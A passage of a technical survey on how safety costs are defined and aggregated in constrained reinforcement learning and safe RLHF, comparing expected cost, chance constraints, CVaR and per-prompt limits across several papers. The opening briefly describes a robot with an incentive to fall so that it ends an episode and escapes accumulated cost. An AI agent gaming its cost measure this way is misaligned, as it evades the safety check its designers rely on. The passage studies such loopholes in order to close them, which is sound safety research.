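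The robot has an incentive to fall because a fall ends the episode and the remaining steps are treated as safe. A designer can remove this incentive by adding a large cost for the fall, such as the cost of remaining unsafe until the scheduled end. Alternatively, the designer can fix the episode's length, so that a robot that falls stays in the hazard and keeps accumulating cost.

With a peak cost, by contrast, steps after the robot's deepest point in the hazard add nothing to the cost, so the robot has no reason to fall over to avoid those steps. It also has no cost-based reason to leave the hazard.

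Dividing the total cost by the length of the episode removes the advantage of a short episode but can reward a long one. An agent with 2 unsafe steps in 100 has a higher cost per step than one with 3 unsafe steps in 300. In a test by Zhao and colleagues with a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost per episode than several other methods. They explain that the robot took more cautious routes around the hazards, which made its episodes longer. The result isn't evidence that the robot prolonged its episodes to improve its score.

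### Noise and approximation

The results from optimal planning apply to a trained agent to the extent that training finds the best policy for the agent's costs. Several features of training prevent it from finding that policy.

An agent explores by adding randomness to its actions, which can make a linear penalty inexact. Suppose an agent controls the pump that runs best at 3 bar and has a soft limit of 1 bar. Without randomness, any linear weight above 4 keeps the pump within its limit. Now suppose the randomness puts the pressure half a bar above or below the agent's target, with equal probability. With a weight of 5, the agent's best target is 1.5 bar, so the pump is at its limit half the time and 1 bar over it the other half.

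The weight is too small because, near the limit, a slightly higher target increases the slack in only half of the outcomes, so the expected penalty rises at only half the full rate. To make the agent aim for 0.5 bar and never exceed the limit, the designer needs a weight of at least 10. Richards' smoothed penalty also applied only half its weight at the limit, with a similar result. If training later removes the randomness, a weight of 5 is enough again.

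Randomness affects a peak even more. At a target of 1.5 bar, the pump is within its limit at half of all steps on average, but it has a 99.9% chance of being 1 bar over at least once in ten steps. The expected peak is therefore almost 1 bar, and it can't fall much unless the agent changes its target or explores less. After the first excess of 1 bar, later ones don't raise the running maximum.

Neural networks add errors because the agent has to estimate future costs from limited experience. Zhao and colleagues tested a swimming robot that had to avoid one hazard. A safety layer that corrected each action with a learned linear model of the cost produced an average total cost of 10.0 per episode, compared with 0.5 for the method that ignored safety. In the drone test with one hazard, the same kind of layer had the lowest cost of any method. Zhao and colleagues attribute its failures to the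 linear model, which becomes inaccurate when the robot's motion is strongly nonlinear. An error of this size can easily matter more than the difference between a total and a maximum.

SCPO's guarantee applies to an expected value, so individual violations remain possible even if training works perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a separate safety monitor, such as a limit on the control signals, before using the trained policies where safety is critical.

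### Learning the cost from labels

All these methods assume that the designer can write down the right cost for each step. A cost of 1 per unsafe step is wrong if the harm depends on how deep the violation is. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that a budget only moves the difficulty from designing a good reward to designing a good safety cost. They reply that an agent could learn the cost from human judgments, and that a learned cost may transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

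In *TraCeS*, Low and Kumar (2025) assume that designers often don't know the cost function or the budget, because specifying them would require anticipating every kind of unsafe behaviour. They train a model on a small number of safety labels and use it to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome.

Such a model still has to learn how harm depends on a violation's depth and duration, and the labelled examples may not reveal this. Suppose people label whole episodes as safe or unsafe, and every unsafe episode contains a violation that is both deep and long. A cost based on depth and a cost based on duration would then fit the labels equally well. Telling them apart would require some episodes with a brief, deep violation and others with a long, shallow one.

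## Safety costs across episodes and users

Once a designer has decided how to score the steps of an episode, each episode has a single safety cost. This cost varies between episodes because the agent's actions and surroundings are partly random. To limit it, the designer has to combine the costs of many possible episodes into one number, and can again count the violations, add up their sizes or look only at the largest. The same choice arises for language models, with answers to users' prompts in place of episodes.

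### Five ways to combine episodes

Let C be the safety cost of one episode, and let τ be the most that the designer will accept in a single episode. Five measures are common:

- The expected cost is the average of C over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability. An agent's cost budget usually limits this number.
- The probability of violation is the chance that C exceeds τ. A limit on this probability is a chance constraint.
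- The expected excess is the average of max(0, C − τ). A limit on it is an integrated chance constraint.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of C over a chosen worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5%.
- The worst case is the highest C that can occur.

An invented example has 100 equally likely episodes, with τ set to zero. Policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 100 in one episode and zero in the other 99.

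| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | Linear |
| Probability of violation | 1 | 0.01 | Count |
| Expected excess | 1 | 1 | Linear |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 | Between linear and peak |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 | Peak |

If the 100 costs were slacks at 100 time steps, the probability of violation would be the violation count divided by 100, the expected excess would be the total slack divided by 100, and the worst case would be the peak slack.

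Policy B satisfies a chance constraint that allows violations in 5% of episodes, and A does not. The reverse is true for a limit of 5 on the CVaR. Both policies have the same expected excess only because τ is zero. If the designer accepts a cost of 1 per episode (τ = 1), the expected excess is 0 for A and 0.99 for B.

*On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) explains the name "integrated". The expected excess equals the probability of exceeding τ by more than s, integrated over every s from zero upwards. For A, that probability is 1 for every s below 1, so the integral is 1 × 1 = 1. For B, it is 0.01 for every s below 100, so the integral is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

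Chance constraints are hard to optimise for the same reason as violation counts. According to *On Integrated Chance Constraints in ALM for Pension Funds* (2015), the set of acceptable plans isn't convex, and Haneveld addressed this by dropping the 0–1 variables, which gives integrated chance constraints. In the boiler drum, relaxing the 0–1 variables turned the violation count into a linear penalty in much the same way.

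For a worst share ε, *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2021) defines CVaR as

> the minimum over γ of γ + (1/ε) · average of max(0, C − γ).

With ε = 0.05, policy B gets 0 + 20 × 1 = 20 at γ = 0 and 100 at γ = 100, and 20 is the minimum over all γ. For policy A, the best γ is 1, which gives 1. The formula resembles a peak penalty with one shared slack γ, except that costs may exceed γ, with the expected excess multiplied by 1/ε. As ε shrinks, this multiplier grows until the best γ is the largest cost, and CVaR becomes the worst-case cost. At ε = 1, CVaR is the expected cost.

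A designer could also limit a percentile of the cost, but *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that percentiles often understate the risk because they ignore how large the costs above them are. The 95th percentile is 1 for A and 0 for B. B's would still be 0 if its bad episode had a cost of 10,000, but its CVaR would rise to 2,000.

### One price on the average cost

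The training methods that adjust a penalty weight automatically use a Lagrange multiplier λ. With a cost budget d, they maximise

> average reward − λ · (average cost − d).

The multiplier λ penalizes cost linearly, so one more unit of cost in any of the 100 episodes lowers this objective by λ/100, however much cost that episode already has.

This objective subtracts λ from the reward of both policy A and policy B. If the budget is 0.5, both policies exceed it by 0.5, so λ rises at the same rate under either one. If B earns slightly more reward than A, B has the higher objective value at every λ.

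The designer can change this by transforming each episode's cost before averaging. If each violating episode scores 1 and every other episode 0, the average is the probability of violation, so A loses λ and B loses only λ/100. If the designer squares the costs instead, A still loses λ but B loses 100λ. CVaR is harder to use because training also has to find γ. No such transformation can produce the worst case, which depends on how the episodes compare with one another.

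An agent that learns while in use has a different policy in each episode, so if signed violations are added up across episodes, a good episode can cancel an earlier bad one. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, object that avoiding a collision doesn't repair an earlier crash, so they add up only the positive part of each episode's violation. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and three episodes have expected costs of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The signed violations are −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1, which add up to zero, but the positive parts add up to 0.4.

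Stradi and colleagues take the positive part after averaging over the random outcomes of each episode's policy. An agent that always used policy A would therefore have the same violation per episode, 0.5, as one that always used policy B. Under their measure, episodes cannot offset one another, but the possible outcomes of a single episode can.

The accumulated violation provably grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, plus a term for how much the rewards and costs drift during training. The drift term can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. If it does, the bound no longer guarantees that the average violation per episode shrinks, which is consistent with an earlier proof that no algorithm can keep both the violation and the lost reward low when an adversary chooses the costs.

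### The average-cost limit in Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Training then raises the score the reward model gives the language model's answers, while penalising large departures from the language model's original behaviour. If one score covers both helpfulness and harm, that score determines how training resolves every conflict between them.

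*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, uses separate models to score how helpful and how harmful an answer is. The model that scores harm, called the cost model, gives safe answers negative scores and unsafe answers positive ones. Each answer is an episode with a single safety cost at its end. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost, over all prompts and answers, at or below a limit.

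Safe RLHF updates the language model and the multiplier in turn, and estimates the average cost from a moving average of the cost model's scores. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to more than text, gives the update as

> ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J,

where α sets the speed and J is the average cost relative to the limit. Nothing else about the costs affects λ.

Because safe answers have negative costs, they can offset unsafe ones, as low-cost steps could within an episode. Two answers with costs of −3 and +2 average −0.5 and pass a limit of zero, even though the second is unsafe. If only the positive parts count, the costs become 0 and 2, and their average of 1 exceeds the limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

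The scale of the scores makes the offset particularly doubtful. In the cost model that Peng and colleagues describe, a score is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would judge the answer unsafe. A score of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a score of −10 to practically zero. Lowering one answer from −3 to −10 therefore reduces the risk by at most 5 percentage points. In the average score, however, this cancels out raising another answer from −3 to +4, where the probability of being judged unsafe is 98%.

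### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues want every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), penalises the average of max(0, C), so it uses the expected excess with a threshold of zero. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the two scoring models rate the answers.
2. For safe answers, training considers only helpfulness.
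3. For unsafe answers, training weighs helpfulness against λ times the cost.
4. The penalty weight λ rises by an amount proportional to the batch's average excess, up to a fixed maximum.

An average excess can't be negative, so λ never falls. In Safe RLHF, λ falls whenever the average cost is below the limit, which reduces the penalty on any answers that are still unsafe.

Peng and colleagues tested both methods on two small language models, with a limit of zero. The average cost and the first safe share in the table come from the cost model. The second safe share comes from GPT-4, which judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

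| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

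After Safe RLHF, 23% of the Llama model's answers were still unsafe, even though its average cost was far below the limit. In another test, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

RePO differs from Safe RLHF in more than the positive part, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that alone. The weight can only rise in RePO, unlike in Safe RLHF. RePO's average costs are also lower, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger overall push towards safety.

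RePO stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but its penalty is still linear. Policies A and B have the same average excess, and lowering a score from 50 to 49 reduces the penalty as much as lowering one from 2 to 1. This wouldn't matter if training could remove every violation, but RePO still left 4% and 9% of answers unsafe by the cost model's own scores, so the linear penalty influenced which violations remained.

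### Other limits on the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a positive part, but applies it after averaging. The scores −3 and +2 average −0.5, whose positive part is zero, so the pair has no penalty. The paper limits the average because, it argues, a limit on every possible answer would make training "brittle" and dominated by the largest violation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a limit on every possible answer, but relaxes it to a limit on the expected cost because it considers the original problem too hard to solve with neural networks.

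A high-confidence guarantee may also concern the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the risk that training on a finite sample produces a model that exceeds its average-cost limit. The guarantee covers the probability that the average meets the limit, so it doesn't bound the share of harmful answers. Policy B could pass with complete confidence if the limit on its average cost were 1.

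### Limiting the share of bad outcomes

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies a chance constraint to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on new data. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. For each example in a set of safe answers, the paper measures the degradation Δ, the drop in the logarithm of the answer's probability since fine-tuning began. The constraint allows at most 5% of the examples to have a Δ above 0.1.

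They prove that a limit on the mean doesn't guarantee such a share. If the mean may be at most 1, for instance, 9% of the examples can have a degradation of 11 while the rest have none. Their proof covers only shares below the mean limit divided by the threshold. If no degradation is negative, a mean of at most 1 ensures that no more than 10% of the examples have a degradation above 10. But actual values of Δ can be negative, and improvements on some examples can then offset any number of failures in the mean.

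Training needs a smooth slope, but a count changes in jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it, max(0, 1 + β(Δ − 0.1)). With β = 10, the value in their main experiments, this simplifies to max(0, 10Δ). Limiting its average to 0.05 is the same as limiting the average positive part of Δ to 0.005, so they enforce an integrated chance constraint.

Limiting the average degradation to 0.005 still ensures that at most 5% of examples degrade by more than 0.1, because a larger share would push the average over 0.005 by itself. The limit on the average is also stricter than the chance constraint. For example, a degradation of 1 in 1% of the examples satisfies the chance constraint but makes the average 0.01, twice the limit.

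The fine-tuning data in these tests included harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model gave harmful answers to 35% of test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning for sentiment classification raised the share to 55%, while the constrained method kept it at 34%. The main comparison doesn't include the same method with a limit on the average, so it doesn't show how much the shape of the constraint contributed.

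### Limiting the tail

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that compares whole distributions of cost. The method sorts the costs of the trained model's answers and those of a reference model's answers, compares the two lists rank by rank, and requires the weighted sum of the improvements to reach a minimum. The weights can be equal across ranks, or they can be CVaR weights, which count only the most harmful answers.

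The sum counts only improvements, so if all ranks have equal weight, a model could pass by making its safe answers safer while its worst answers became worse. Suppose 90% of the ranks improve by 20 and the worst 10% deteriorate by 50. The weighted sum of the improvements is 0.9 × 20 = 18, above the 10 required in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee of lower risk depends on the deteriorations vanishing.

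They trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times for each set of weights. Since the weights were the main difference between these versions, the results test the effect of shape more directly than a comparison between separate methods:

| Training | Safe answers (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 |
| Equal weights | 92% ± 5 |
| CVaR weights | 97% ± 0 |
| Weight near a single percentile | 88% ± 10 |

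The CVaR version gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its helpfulness scores were lower. This trade-off is expected because CVaR ignores the better part of the distribution. On an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts, a separate language model rated the CVaR version's answers safer than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and less safe in 25%, with the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

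The right size for the worst share depends on the application. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, suggest a small share for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. The method in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) needs a new training run for each share. Liu and colleagues train one model at many shares and give it the desired share as an input, so users can change the setting without retraining. They apply CVaR to the lowest rewards, which is the same idea as applying it to the highest costs, with the sign reversed.

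### One prompt or many

An answer's cost depends on the prompt and on chance, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Averaging over both can hide who bears the harm. Consider two invented systems that each serve 100 equally common prompts, where a harmful answer has a cost of 1:

- The first always gives a harmful answer to one of the prompts and never to the others.
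- The second gives a harmful answer to every prompt 1% of the time.

Both systems have an expected cost of 0.01. If the designer pools all the answers, both have a CVaR of 0.2 for the worst 5%. Only the second system satisfies a 5% chance constraint on each prompt separately.

Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR for each prompt and then average over prompts. In the first system, one prompt has a CVaR of 1 and the others have a CVaR of 0, for an average of 0.01. In the second, every prompt has a CVaR of 0.2. The first system scores much better, although anyone who sends its one bad prompt gets a harmful answer every time. Taking the tail within each prompt protects against rare harmful answers to a given prompt, but it doesn't protect users whose prompts the model handles badly.

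When a model answers a prompt, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability of a violation among the answers that the system accepts. The limit can differ between prompts. Filtering answers by the model's confidence doesn't ensure that violations stay within the limit. For example, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a tenth of its answers are wrong.

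*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies a separate limit to each training example. Each limit has its own multiplier, so a difficult prompt can have a large multiplier without raising the multipliers for easy ones, which isn't possible with the single multiplier of an average limit. In the paper's safety test, the model had to refuse every unsafe prompt with at least a certain probability, and every safe prompt with at most another.

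The mean loss over the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with separate limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a test on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues also tightened the average limit and raised the fixed penalty. Both changes reduced moderate violations, but the largest ones persisted. The improvements from separate limits extended to test examples, which have no multipliers of their own, though they leave a proof of this for later work.

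Some examples may conflict with the task or have wrong labels, so the method can also give each example's limit its own slack u, with a penalty of β times the average of u². The method uses this instead of a chance constraint, which would allow arbitrarily large violations on a small share of examples. By the shadow-price rule, each slack is proportional to its example's multiplier, so violations spread over many examples.

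| Limits | Harmless answers | Distance from the helpful reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, no slack | 96% | 0.20 |
| Separate, β = 20 | 77% | 0.12 |
| Separate, β = 10 | 60% | 0.09 |

### The price of stricter limits

A stricter limit can make a model much less useful, depending on the task. When Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned the Qwen model to classify sentiment, their limit lowered its accuracy only from 97% to 96%. When they trained it on school mathematics, the limit reduced harmful answers from 64% to 36% but also lowered accuracy from 63% to 27%. Checking the constraint roughly doubled the time per training step.

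Limits on individual prompts can reduce a model's performance less than a limit on the average. In a test by Hounie and colleagues, a model with separate limits refused every unsafe prompt and lost 5% on a measure of how often a judge preferred its answers. Models trained with an average limit or a rival method lost 9% at the same refusal rate. A single multiplier high enough for the hardest prompts is unnecessarily high for the rest, which would explain the difference.

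Estimating a tail also takes more data than estimating an average. A batch of 100 answers contains only five from the worst 5%, and each counts 20 times as much as it would in an average, which magnifies any error in its score. Liu and colleagues show that the errors in their training updates shrink as the batches grow. A single percentile depends on even fewer answers, which may be why the percentile version of Chittepu and colleagues' method varied so much between runs.

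If violations are as rare as policy B's, a random sample of 100 episodes contains none 37% of the time, and every measure in the first table, including the expected cost, is then zero. It takes about 300 episodes to reduce the chance of a sample with no violations to 5%.

No sample can establish the worst case, because it may not include a rarer, more harmful outcome. A language model normally assigns some probability, however small, to every possible answer, so its worst case is the most harmful answer possible. Training changes the probability of that answer but not its harm, so a literal worst-case limit would reject nearly every model.
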